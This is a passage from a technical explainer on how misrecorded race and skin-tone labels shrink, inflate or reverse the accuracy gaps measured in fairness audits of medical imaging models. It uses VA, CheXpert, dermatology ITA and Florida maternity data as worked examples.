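If CheXpert, where 6% of patients are Black, had the VA's error rates, the predictive values would be about 82% for the "Black" label and 99.6% for the other labels combined. The "Black" figure is lower than the VA's 94.1% because Black patients are a smaller share of the dataset, so people from other groups make up more of the patients labelled "Black". The highest possible AUC would then be about 0.91. The CheXpert model scored 0.98, which requires a predictive value of at least 96% for the "Black" label.

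An important weakness of this calculation is that it covers only errors unrelated to anything in the X-ray. If clerks label people by their appearance, and the same ancestry affects both appearance and whatever the model detects, then the model may reproduce the clerks' errors and be scored as correct. So the result is good evidence that "Black" labels in CheXpert are consistent, but not that they came from the patients. It also provides no evidence about the patients whose labels are least reliable elsewhere. Banerjee and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets coded them differently, and Native American patients because there were too few.

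A race-prediction model can't replace the missing labels, because it learns from the recorded ones, including any consistent mistakes, and can only predict the categories in its training data. Someone at the hospital has to ask patients how they identify, which is no longer possible for a public dataset without names.

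## How wrong group labels change a measured accuracy gap

When some patients have the wrong label, the accuracy measured for a group partly reflects the model's accuracy on patients who don't belong to it. The effect is easiest to work out when label errors are independent of the model's mistakes, meaning that among patients who truly belong to one group, the model is right equally often whether their labels are correct or wrong. Epidemiologists call the same problem non-differential misclassification, and call the dependent kind differential. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the usual rule that non-differential errors make a measured effect smaller, "with some exceptions". Both the rule and the exceptions apply to accuracy gaps.

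### Two groups and independent error

In a hypothetical test of a skin model, 10% of the 20,000 patients have dark skin. The model is right for 70% of the dark-skinned patients and 85% of the light-skinned ones, so the true accuracy gap is 15 percentage points. The skin colour labels are correct for 80% of the dark-skinned patients (a sensitivity of 0.80) and 95% of the light-skinned ones (a specificity of 0.95).

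| | Truly dark | Truly light | Total | Correct diagnoses | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dark | 1,600 | 900 | 2,500 | 1,885 | 75.4% |
| Labelled light | 400 | 17,100 | 17,500 | 14,815 | 84.7% |

The measured gap is 9.3 points. Most of the reduction from the true gap comes from the 900 light-skinned patients in the top row. They are only 5% of all light-skinned patients, but they make up 36% of the people labelled dark, and the model does well on them.

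The same result follows from the predictive values of the two labels. Let PPV be the share of people labelled dark who are dark (here 1,600 / 2,500, or 0.64) and NPV the share of people labelled light who are light (17,100 / 17,500, or 0.977). Each measured accuracy is then a weighted average of the two true accuracies:

accuracy of "dark" label = PPV × dark accuracy + (1 − PPV) × light accuracy

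accuracy of "light" label = (1 − NPV) × dark accuracy + NPV × light accuracy

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets is 0.617 in this example, and 0.617 × 15 is 9.3. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove this relation for any fairness measure that compares an average between two groups. They were interested in training models, where the factor tells developers how strict to be. To keep the true gap under 5 points with these labels, a developer would have to keep the measured gap under 3.1. (One sentence after their proof has the scaling backwards, but the theorem itself is correct.)

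If both labels are always right, the factor is 1. If PPV and NPV add up to 1, the label contains no information about the group and the measured gap is zero. The factor is negative only if the label is worse than random, meaning that dark-skinned patients are less likely than light-skinned ones to be labelled dark. So with two groups and independent error, a label that is better than random can shrink the measured gap but can't create or reverse one, except by chance in a finite sample.

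The factor depends on the mix of patients as well as the quality of the labelling. In the next table, the true gap stays at 15 points and one thing changes at a time.

| Truly dark | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.977 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.000 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.938 | 14.1 |
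| 50% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.826 | 11.5 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 3.6 |

Correctly labelling every dark-skinned patient barely helps recover the true accuracy gap if raters still label 5% of light-skinned patients as dark. Removing those false "dark" labels restores nearly the whole gap, even if raters then miss 60% of the dark-skinned patients. The same error rates would make a 15-point gap look like 3.6 points in a dataset where only 2% of patients have dark skin. In many dermatology datasets, the share of dark-skinned patients is closer to 2% than to half.

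### The Veterans Affairs labels

Real predictive values for the formula come from the comparison of observer-assigned with self-identified race at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In the next table, the true accuracy gap is between people who identify with a group and everyone else.

| Label | Sensitivity | PPV | NPV | Share of the true gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 94.0% | 94.1% | 98.6% | 93% |
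| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.3% | 86.8% | 99.1% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 86.0% | 78.1% | 99.4% | 77% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 31.8% | 48.4% | 99.8% | 48% |

The Asian or Pacific Islander label preserves more of an accuracy gap than the Hispanic label, despite its much lower sensitivity, because a larger share of the patients given the label belong to the group. The 8,433 Asian and Pacific Islander patients to whom staff gave a different label are under 1% of all patients without the Asian or Pacific Islander label, so they hardly affect the accuracy measured for those patients.

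Label errors distorted the measured gap much more for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, although their label had almost the same sensitivity and specificity. The group is so small that half of the patients given this label belonged to other groups. A model that was 10 points less accurate for American Indian and Alaska Native patients would therefore appear to be about 5 points less accurate. Sohn and colleagues warn that observer-recorded race may lead researchers to underestimate disparities.

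These percentages could be wrong for a particular audit because the formula treats everyone outside the group as one population. It's exact only if the patients wrongly labelled as members are representative of that population, or if the model is equally accurate throughout it. The first condition roughly holds for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, as 80% of the patients wrongly given that label were White, and White patients were 76% of everyone outside the group. The predictive values also change with the patient mix. With CheXpert's 6% share of Black patients, the same error rates would make the measured gap between Black patients and everyone else about 82% of the true gap, not 93%.

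Low sensitivity also leaves fewer patients in the group, which makes the estimate less certain. It distorts the measured gap unless the missed patients are typical of the group, as they would be if label errors were independent.

### Gaps in missed disease

Fairness tests often compare how many cases of a disease the model detects in each group, rather than overall accuracy. This measure includes only patients with the disease, so the predictive values must be calculated from those patients. Lamy and colleagues therefore use a separate pair of values for this measure.

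The PPV of a "dark" label can be much lower among melanoma patients than among all patients. In the skin example, suppose 5% of dark-skinned patients and 20% of light-skinned patients have melanoma, and the labels are equally accurate for patients with and without it. Of the 20,000 patients, 260 have melanoma and a "dark" label, but only 80 of those have dark skin. The PPV among melanoma patients is therefore 0.31, half the value for all patients. If a model's sensitivity for melanoma were 15 percentage points lower in dark skin, the measured gap would be only 4.5 points. An audit using labels that look acceptable overall could therefore fail to detect most of the gap in missed melanomas, the most serious kind of error.

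Some tests use a ratio instead of a difference. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the worst group's rate by the best group's, so 1 means equal performance. In the first skin example, the ratio is 0.82 for the true accuracies and 0.89 for the measured ones. Under a rule requiring at least 0.85, the model would fail if the labels were right but would pass with the labels as they are.

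### More than two groups

With three or more groups, even independent label errors can create or reverse a measured accuracy gap between two of them, because the wrongly labelled patients may come from a third group whose accuracy is unrelated to theirs.

In Veterans Affairs records, staff could once choose "Hispanic Black" as a single category. Of the patients they gave that label, only 20% identified as Hispanic Black in 2004, while 44% identified as Hispanic White, 21% as White and 12% as African American. If a model were 10 points less accurate for Hispanic White patients and equally accurate for everyone else, an audit using the old labels would find it 4.4 points less accurate for "Hispanic Black" patients than for "White" ones, even though it is equally accurate for patients who identify as Hispanic Black and those who identify as White.

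Ordered scales such as FST have the same problem. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes a three-level scale on which raters confuse only levels 2 and 3. The measured difference between those two levels will shrink, as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. But the measured difference between either of them and level 1 can grow or shrink. If a model does badly only at level 3, the level 3 cases mislabelled as level 2 will make it look bad at level 2 as well.

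The table comparing two crowds' labels for the same 15,230 atlas photographs can serve as an error matrix for the six skin types. The calculation below treats Centaur Labs' label as the true type and Scale AI's as the label in the dataset. Neither crowd's labels are the true types, so the calculation only illustrates the effect of errors of a realistic size and pattern. In the first scenario, the model's accuracy falls steadily as skin gets darker, and in the second it is poor only for type VI.

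| Type | Steady decline: true | Measured | Poor only on VI: true | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90% | 89.4% | 85% | 85.0% |
| II | 86% | 87.5% | 85% | 85.0% |
| III | 82% | 83.8% | 85% | 85.0% |
| IV | 78% | 80.2% | 85% | 84.8% |
| V | 74% | 76.1% | 85% | 82.8% |
| VI | 70% | 72.7% | 65% | 73.8% |

In the first scenario, where accuracy declines steadily from type I to type VI, Scale AI's tendency to choose darker types puts lighter-skinned people into every group from II to VI. This raises the measured accuracy for type V by 2 points and shrinks the gap between types I and VI from 20 points to 16.7. In the second scenario, 44% of the images labelled VI belong to lighter types, which hides almost half of the accuracy gap for type VI. In addition, 11% of the images labelled V are really type VI, which lowers the measured accuracy for type V by 2 points and creates a gap where there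 was none.

With a small change to the second scenario, the label errors reverse the accuracy gap. If the model's true accuracy on type V were 87%, 2 points higher than on type I, its measured accuracy would be 1.3 points lower on type V than on type I.

Merging types V and VI removes the errors caused by confusing one with the other. In the second scenario, the merged group's true accuracy is 6.1 points below that of types I to IV, and the measured difference is 4.8 points. But neither figure shows that one type is 20 points worse than the rest. An auditor therefore has to choose between a detailed result that label errors distort and a coarser one that averages one type's low accuracy with the other's.

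Errors that skip a category can distort a measured gap more. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review of studies of workers exposed to diesel fumes, notes that independent errors can exaggerate an effect, especially between categories that aren't neighbours. This is a fairly minor issue for FST, because the two crowds rarely differed by more than one type. Race categories have no order, so a wrong label can move someone from any group to any other.

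Celis and colleagues use an error matrix that goes in the opposite direction, from each true group to the labels its members receive. They assume that more than half of every group gets the right label. The Veterans Affairs labels don't meet this assumption for American Indian and Alaska Native, Asian and Pacific Islander, and Hispanic Black patients. The crowd labels don't meet it for skin types I, III and IV, if Centaur Labs' labels are treated as correct.

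### Errors related to the model's mistakes

Skin colour labels and the model's predictions usually come from the same photograph, so anything that makes the photograph misleading can affect both. When it does, a false accuracy gap can appear even with only two groups.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, everyone has exactly the same skin colour, but 200 of the photographs are dimly lit. The model is right on 65% of the dim photographs and 85% of the others. Raters label the skin as dark in 60% of the dim photographs and 10% of the others.

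| | Dim | Well lit | Total | Correct diagnoses | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dark | 120 | 80 | 200 | 146 | 73% |
| Labelled light | 80 | 720 | 800 | 664 | 83% |

The audit measures a 10-point accuracy gap between skin colour groups, even though every image in the dataset shows the same skin colour. The gap reflects a real weakness of the model, which is less accurate on images taken in dim light. Collecting more training images of dark skin would be the wrong remedy.

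Glare can reverse the measured accuracy gap because it makes skin look lighter and also hides the lesion. In a hypothetical set of 500 dark-skinned and 500 light-skinned patients, with one photograph each, glare affects 100 photographs of dark-skinned patients and 50 of light-skinned patients. The model is right on 80% of clear photographs and 40% of those with glare, whatever the skin colour, so its true accuracy is 72% for dark-skinned patients and 76% for light-skinned patients. If raters label all skin with glare as light and all other skin correctly, the "dark" group contains 400 clear photographs, and the model's accuracy on it is 80%. The "light" group contains 450 clear photographs and 150 with glare, and accuracy on it is 70%. An audit using these labels would find the model 10 percentage points more accurate for dark-skinned patients, when it is actually 4 points less accurate for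 them.

Both examples are simplified. Cook and colleagues found that human raters partly allow for poor lighting, so labels computed from pixels are more prone to this problem. Groh and colleagues list other differences between clinical photographs that could affect labels, including the body part, the camera angle and how much the disease has changed the skin's colour. A rash that covers the whole picture in dark patches might well confuse both the rater and the model.

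Errors in race labels can also be related to the model's errors. A patient who arrives unconscious can't answer the registration clerk, who may guess or leave the field empty. Very ill patients' X-rays may also be harder for a model to interpret. If the clerk usually guesses "White", the hardest images of minority patients end up in the White group, which makes the model look fairer than it is. How often this happens is unknown, but research cited by Edgar and colleagues found that errors on death certificates varied with the cause of death, so it isn't safe to assume that label errors in hospital records are independent of model errors.

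### Skin colour near the dividing line

Dependent error can arise even without a shared cause such as dim light. Skin colour is continuous, so a test that sorts people into "light" and "dark" needs a cutoff. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that when measurements such as diet are split into categories, people near the cutoff are the most likely to be misclassified, and their outcomes also differ from those of people far from it. The category error is then related to the outcome, even if the original measurement error was purely random.

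In the first skin example, suppose accuracy is 80% for the half of the 2,000 dark-skinned patients who are just over the line and 60% for the half who are well over it. Among the light-skinned patients, accuracy is 81% for the 2,000 near the line and 85.5% for the other 16,000. The group averages are still 70% and 85%. If raters make as many errors as before, but only on patients near the line, the measured gap is 12.7 points instead of 9.3. Accuracy is similar for the patients who swap groups, so the swaps change the group averages less, and the simple formula overstates how much the gap shrinks in this case.

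Wrong labels can even make the measured gap too large. Suppose raters label the same 400 borderline dark-skinned patients as light, but never label a light-skinned patient as dark. The "dark" group then loses some of its easiest cases, and the measured gap is 17.4 points, 2.4 more than the true gap. Something similar could happen with race if observers recognise only some members of a group and the model is less accurate for those members than for the ones they miss.

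### Models that pass a test on the wrong groups

Developers sometimes train a model under a fairness constraint, such as a requirement that every group's error rate be close to the average. If they enforce the constraint using unreliable labels, the model may satisfy it for the labelled groups but violate it for the actual groups. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit on how large that violation can be.

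Their limit uses the total variation distance between two populations, which is the largest difference between them in how common any characteristic is. If 30% of the people labelled dark have some feature and 40% of the truly dark-skinned people have it, the distance is at least 0.10. A model that meets the constraint exactly for everyone with a given label can violate it for the true group by at most this distance. For constraints on accuracy or error rates, a distance of 0.10 allows a violation of up to 10 percentage points. The limit holds whether or not the label errors are independent.

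Calculating the distance requires knowing the true groups, but Wang and colleagues also show that it's no larger than the share of the true group with a wrong label, provided the labelled group and the true group are the same size. The sizes are nearly equal for African American patients in the Veterans Affairs data, where 177,254 people were labelled African American and 177,541 identified that way. Staff had mislabelled 6% of those who identified as African American. So if a model were tuned until its accuracy for the labelled group equalled its overall accuracy, its accuracy for patients who identify as African American could still differ from the overall figure by up to 6 points.

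The condition fails for the smaller groups. For example, only 2,272 people had the American Indian or Alaska Native label, but 3,459 identified that way. When the sizes differ, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1 minus the lower of the label's sensitivity and PPV. For this group the limit is 68 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

These are worst cases, which occur only when the label errors fall on the patients whose mislabelling distorts the gap most. With two groups and independent error, a measured gap of exactly zero means a true gap of zero, because the formula only multiplies the true gap. Dependent errors are more likely when a model takes the recorded group as an input, because a wrong label then directly changes the prediction. The theorem also covers such models.

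Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of simpler errors. They randomly changed the race labels of between 10% and 50% of people in US census records used to predict who earns over $50,000, and did the same with education groups in a Taiwanese dataset on credit card defaults. Models trained to satisfy fairness constraints on the altered labels still satisfied them, but violated the constraints for the true groups by more as more labels were changed. The models' overall error rates stayed about the same as with correct labels, so neither overall accuracy nor the fairness test on the altered labels revealed these violations.

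### Chance in small groups

All the figures so far assume groups large enough for chance not to matter, but dark-skinned groups in dermatology test sets are seldom that large. Scale AI labelled 635 of the 16,577 images in Fitzpatrick 17k as type VI, so a test set of a random tenth of the images would contain about 63. If the model's true accuracy on type VI is 70%, its measured accuracy will fall between about 59% and 81% in 95 out of 100 such test sets, which means a true gap of 10 points could easily be measured as zero or as 20 points.

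Label error makes this worse because it shrinks the measured gap, and a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. The number of patients needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size. When label error reduces the gap to 62% of its true size, as in the first skin example, detecting it takes about 2.6 times as many patients as with perfect labels. For the American Indian or Alaska Native label, it takes about 4.3 times as many.

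Small groups also often have the least accurate labels. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), which studies statistical estimates of people's group membership, notes that these estimates may be substantially less accurate for the smallest groups, which can cause considerable error in measured disparities.

Chance is equally likely to raise or lower the measured difference in accuracy between two named groups. But when researchers compare many groups by subtracting the lowest accuracy from the highest, chance makes the gap too large on average, because the highest score is probably due partly to good luck and the lowest partly to bad luck. The next table shows the expected gap when 600 test images are divided equally among the groups and the model's true accuracy is 85% in every group.

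| Groups | Images in each | Expected gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 200 | 4.3 points |
| 6 | 100 | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 60 | 14.2 points |

A team that replaced its six FST labels with ten MST labels could therefore expect to measure a gap about 5 points larger, even if its model were perfectly fair. The team could easily mistake this increase for a bias it had missed when using FST.

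Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, including the highest-minus-lowest gap, its ratio version and the average distance from the mean. In simulations with 5,000 people split into between 5 and 150 groups, all six exaggerated the true differences. For one of them, the variance between groups, they could work out the exaggeration exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

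The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one group's accuracy. Subtracting the last term removes the exaggeration without excluding small groups from the analysis.

Error bars are less reliable than they seem. They are commonly calculated with the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the test data and repeats the calculation on each. This resampling adds random variation to the variation already present in the test data. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance in accuracy between groups excluded the true value, zero, in all 1,000 runs. An interval corrected for both sources of variation included zero in over 99% of runs.

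They then applied both methods to a model that predicts income from the same US census records. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test set, or about 130 people. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age in how often the model recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals were consistent with no difference.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) shows how the number of skin tone groups changes the measured gap. The researchers trained four kinds of neural network to separate benign from malignant lesions in two public datasets, HAM10000 and BCN20000, and estimated skin tone from the pixels around the lesion. They divided the patients into three skin tone groups and then into six, keeping the networks' predictions the same. Averaged over all networks and datasets,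 the accuracy gap rose from 10.4 to 16.6 points. The gap in F1, a score that combines missed cancers and false alarms, rose from 7.5 to 29.1.

Paxton and colleagues take the increase as a sign that broad groups average away local differences in performance, though they also attribute part of it to very small groups. Some increase was almost certain. If the six groups come from splitting the three, each larger group's accuracy is an average of the accuracies of its parts. The highest accuracy among the six is then at least as high as the highest among the three, and the lowest is at least as low. The accuracy gap therefore can't shrink, even if skin tone has no effect on accuracy.

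The F1 gap grew by 2 to 7 points in BCN20000, which Paxton and colleagues consider the more reliable dataset, and by 33 to 42 points in HAM10000, where some groups had very few images. The larger increase is more likely to come from a few misclassified lesions than from a bias that didn't show when the data was divided into three groups.

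## Audits of the same model repeated with different labels

Researchers can test how much a fairness result depends on the labels by running a model once and then grouping its predictions in several ways. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) did this with a skin lesion classifier. Public collections of dermoscopic images seldom record skin colour, so earlier papers had calculated it from the pixels, each by its own method. The classifier's accuracy fell as skin got darker under one set of labels, rose under another, and was lowest for both the lightest and the darkest skin under a third.

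### How ITA is computed from an image

All these methods calculate the individual typology angle (ITA) from lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*). A program that starts from a photograph has to select the pixels that show healthy skin, turn them into one angle and put that angle in a category.

Much of a dermoscopic image isn't healthy skin, because the image is a close-up of a lesion. Suppose the skin has an L* of 70 and a b* of 15, which gives an ITA of 53°, and the lesion has an L* of 35 and a b* of 12. If lesion pixels make up 30% of what the program counts as skin, the ITA of the average colour falls to 34°, and a light-skinned patient is classed as intermediate. Some programs try to avoid this by using a neural network trained to outline healthy skin. Others count only certain colours as skin, or sample small patches near the edge of the picture, where there is usually no lesion.

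Hair and the dark corners that many dermatoscopes leave in a picture cause the same kind of error, because the formula gives an angle for any colour, whether or not it comes from skin. Sampling near the edge of the picture avoids the lesion but is more likely to include the dark corners, so the image has to be cropped first.

Lighting affects ITA even if the program finds the right pixels. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of 45°, and a slight underexposure that lowers L* to 60 reduces it to 34°. One published remedy, grey-world white balancing, shifts the colours until the picture averages to grey. A picture filled with skin shouldn't average to grey, so the correction may remove some of the yellow that the formula uses.

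There is also no agreed way to turn thousands of pixels into one number. For example, a pixel brightened by glare (L* 75, b* 2) has an individual typology angle of 85°, and one in shadow (L* 45, b* 18) has an angle of −16°. Averaging the two angles gives 35°, or intermediate skin. Averaging L* and b* first gives 60 and 10, which produce an angle of 45°, or light skin.

The cut-offs between categories vary too. Kalb and colleagues start their darkest category at 10°. Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, start theirs at −30°, so skin with an ITA of 0° belongs to type 6 in one paper and type V in the other. Both papers relate the categories to Fitzpatrick types, although ITA does not measure how skin burns or tans.

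### Four methods on 10,015 images

Kalb and colleagues compared four published methods on a standard benchmark of 10,015 dermoscopic images from Austria and Australia, using the same cut-offs for each method.

| Method | How it finds healthy skin | How it gets one angle per image |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | A network trained on hand-outlined images | From the median L* and the median b* |
| Colour limits | Removes the lesion by brightness, then keeps pixels in set colour ranges | From the average colour |
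| Edge patches | Takes eight patches of 20 × 20 pixels near the edge, after removing hair | The average angle of the lightest patch |
| White balance | Corrects the colours, then separates the lesion by brightness | Not clear enough to reproduce |

The four methods gave clearly different distributions of skin tone. The published figures for the white balance method were inconsistent, with 43.2% of the images in a darker group and 63.8% in a lighter one, which adds up to 107%.

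The network and patch methods also disagreed about which images were dark. The patch method assigned the lightest category to every image that the network had placed in the two darkest. The network assigned type 2 to most of the images that the patch method labelled type 6, the darkest.

Part of the trouble with the patch method came from how it calculated the arctangent. The ITA formula takes the arctangent of (L* − 50) / b*, which works as long as b* is positive. It normally is, because skin is yellowish, but the lighting, dermatoscope or camera can push it just below zero. Pale skin with an L* of 70 and a b* of 2 has an angle of 84°. If b* falls to −2, the ordinary arctangent gives −84°, at the far end of the dark range. The arctan2 function takes account of the signs of both numbers and gives 96°, which is still very light.

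When Kalb and colleagues replaced arctan with arctan2 and changed nothing else, about 21.6% of the images moved from a darker category to type 1, the lightest. The others kept their category. Some of the images that moved had not been in the darkest category, probably because the method averages angles within a patch. If half the pixels are at 84° and half at −84°, the average is 0°, and other mixtures can produce an average in any category.

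The team then trained a small neural network to recognise seven kinds of lesion and tested it on 29% of the images, repeating this with three random splits. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the proportion of each kind of lesion that the model recognises, so that common moles don't dominate the result.

| Source of the skin tone labels | Balanced accuracy on the same predictions |
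|---|---|
| Neural network | Falls from type 1 to type 4 |
| Edge patches with arctan | Lower for types 1 and 6 than for types 2 to 5 |
| Edge patches with arctan2 | Lowest for type 1, and generally higher for darker types |

An auditor using the first set of labels would probably ask for more training images of dark skin, but with the third set, the same auditor would conclude that the model disadvantages light-skinned patients.

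Probably none of the three results describes dark skin. The network method and the patch method with arctan2 each put about 99% of the images in the three lightest categories, and only eight images received a rating of type 4 or darker from both. Kalb and colleagues showed those eight to a dermatologist, who judged that the images, though dark, probably showed skin of Fitzpatrick type III or lighter. In the images that the network method rated darkest, it had classified hair as skin or had failed on unusual sites such as the tongue and ears. The patch method failed when a lesion covered all eight patches.

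Kalb and colleagues say only that the dataset presumably includes no dark-skinned patients, since one dermatologist looking at eight images can't rule them out in the other 10,007. But that possibility makes the trends in the table very hard to interpret. If 1% of the images are type 4 or darker, a test set of about 2,900 contains roughly 30 of them, spread over three skin categories and seven diagnoses. With arctan, many more images are labelled dark, but often because the picture is bluish. If one clinic's equipment produced bluish pictures and its patients had harder lesions to classify, the audit would show lower accuracy on "dark skin".

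A second experiment supports the idea that the labels reflect differences between lesions. Kalb and colleagues trained the classifier only on images with an ITA above 41° and tested it on the rest, to measure its performance on skin darker than any in the training images. The results varied with the ITA method, apparently because each method put a different mix of lesions into the test set.

### Pixel-based labels since 2023

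The New York researchers described earlier found almost no agreement between ITA from dermoscopic images and colorimeter readings, which supports the 2023 warning. Researchers have kept using ITA groups, however. In their 2025 comparison of three and six skin tone groups, Paxton and colleagues relied partly on HAM10000, the same set of 10,015 images. They found the largest gaps in that dataset, where the darkest groups may contain hardly any dark skin.

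Shabu and colleagues calculated ITA for 17,728 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive of skin lesion images. They labelled 1,639 images type IV, 55 type V and 1,352 type VI. This distribution is strange because skin colour normally varies gradually across a population, so a collection with that many type VI images should also include many of type V.

The arctangent error would produce this pattern. The paper gives the ITA formula with the ordinary arctangent, which assigns slightly bluish pale skin an angle far below −30° and seldom one in the type V range. The rule for recognising skin pixels also accepts colours on the blue side of grey. Lesion pixels may also contribute, since the paper mentions no step that removes the lesion before calculating ITA. The cause can't be confirmed without seeing the images, but a dermatologist could settle the question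 by looking at a few dozen of them.

Shabu and colleagues trained an image generator on the 1,407 images labelled type V or VI, then used it to make 808 synthetic images to add to the dataset. If those labels were wrong, the generator learned to make more pale skin in odd lighting, and the dataset's shortage of dark skin is as bad as before. No dermatologist had checked the synthetic images, a step that Shabu and colleagues list as future work.

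Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, planned to use ITA groups to compare a melanoma classifier's accuracy between skin tones on 342 images from HAM10000. When they inspected the images labelled dark by ITA, they found that many were dark because of shadows, hair, pigment in the lesion or imaging artefacts. They therefore dropped the groups, and reported the failed check but no accuracy figures by ITA group.

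In another test of the effect of skin colour, they kept 150 lesions unchanged and replaced the skin around each with six synthetic skin tones in turn. An ordinary classifier changed its melanoma decision in 19.8% of these cases, compared with 5.4% for a classifier trained on images with altered backgrounds. This test needs no skin colour label, but it may measure sensitivity to backgrounds in general. In a related test, a model trained with random backgrounds that weren't skin tones did as well as one trained with Fitzpatrick tones (81.6% and 81.0% accuracy). Swapping the background also leaves the lesion looking as it did on light skin.

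The other test used 100 ISIC images of dark skin, half of them melanomas. The ordinary classifier was right on 84.8% of the HAM10000 images but only 64.0% of these. Attia and Mukherjee then set aside 37 images that were statistically unlike the training data, and accuracy on the other 63 was 81.0%. They argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for failing on such unfamiliar images. That may be reasonable when comparing training methods, but a clinic would see images like those 37 from patients with dark skin, so 64.0% is the better guide to how well the model would work for them.

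Other researchers have kept ITA but dropped the categories. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) treats skin tone as a continuous distribution. In *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026) kept the ITA of every pixel. They measured how far each image's distribution was from a fixed reference, and how far the lesion's distribution was from that of the surrounding skin. They used these distances to study networks that outline lesions, on HAM10000 and a second ISIC dataset. Overall skin tone correlated only weakly with the quality of the outlines (mostly below 0.2). The networks made more errors when the lesion and the surrounding skin were similar in colour.

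Analysing skin tone without categories avoids arbitrary cut-offs, but it doesn't correct wrong pixel values or make up for patients missing from the dataset. Paxton and colleagues point out that most of their images fall into types I and II, so they had little chance of detecting an effect of dark skin. Their contrast measure has an advantage over skin tone alone because the lesion and the surrounding skin were photographed in the same light. It also suggests that an apparent gap between skin tone groups could be a gap between faint and conspicuous lesions.

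The problem also occurs outside dermoscopy. *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of virtual humans made from face photographs, extracts skin colour from each portrait in four ways. These can place the same face in different ITA classes, so the study treats the majority result as the true class. This can leave an exposure error uncorrected, because the error affects all four results.

### Where the category boundaries fall

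Even with perfect measurements, researchers must decide how many groups to compare. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, tested how this choice affects models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They combined photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k and a smaller dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images, and divided them into skin types I–II, III–IV and V–VI. They trained each model on 165 images and tested it on 50 images from each group, half of them malignant.

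A model trained on equal numbers from the three groups scored an average AUC of 0.83 on types I–II, 0.86 on types III–IV and 0.93 on types V–VI. It did best on the darkest skin, the reverse of what most audits report. Training a separate model for each group raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.89 for the two lighter groups and left the darkest at 0.93, so the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 0.10 to 0.06.

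They then merged types I to IV into one training group of the same size as before. The model trained on it scored 0.84 on types I–II, down from 0.87 for the specialised model, and 0.86 on types III–IV, down from 0.89. Only the drop for types I–II was statistically significant. Balanced accuracy for that group fell from 79% to 75%, a difference of two images out of 50, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

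This experiment changed the training groups but kept the same test groups, so it is evidence that coarse labels can make a model worse, not that they change an audit. The effect on an audit can be calculated from the published scores. The model trained on all three groups had a balanced accuracy of 76% for types I–II, 81% for III–IV and 85% for V–VI, a gap of 9 points between the lowest and highest. The test groups were equal in size and each was half malignant, so merging the two lighter groups gives a balanced accuracy of 78.5%. This reduces the gap to 6.5 points with the same predictions.

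Shah and colleagues also cite Movva and colleagues, who found that coarse race categories can change the result of a bias assessment in healthcare. The choice of categories often depends on what a hospital recorded. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) uses patient records from several databases. In one, it separates Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and other patients, and puts everyone recorded as Hispanic in the Hispanic group, whatever their race. In two others, including an earlier version of MIMIC, it uses only Black, White and "other", where "other" includes Asian and Hispanic patients and people whose race is unknown.

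### Recorded race in Florida hospitals

No imaging study appears to have repeated an audit with both recorded and self-reported race. The nearest comparison comes from maternity care. Reid, Obure and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, linked hospital records in Florida to birth certificates, on which mothers report their own race and ethnicity. They then calculated the rate of life-threatening complications of childbirth in each group, such as kidney failure or a haemorrhage that required a transfusion. Label errors affect a complication rate in the same way as a model's error rate, because both are averages over the people given a label.

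The statewide analysis covered 727,079 births at 106 hospitals. In the next table, every group except the Hispanic one contains only non-Hispanic women.

| Group | Sensitivity of the hospital label | Predictive value | Complication rate by birth certificate | Rate by hospital record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.7% | 89.6% | 1.24% | 1.26% |
| Black | 91.8% | 95.7% | 2.25% | 2.30% |
| Hispanic | 80.8% | 91.0% | 1.47% | 1.49% |
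| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.3% | 85.4% | 1.67% | 1.62% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28.2% | 25.2% | 1.24% | 2.22% |

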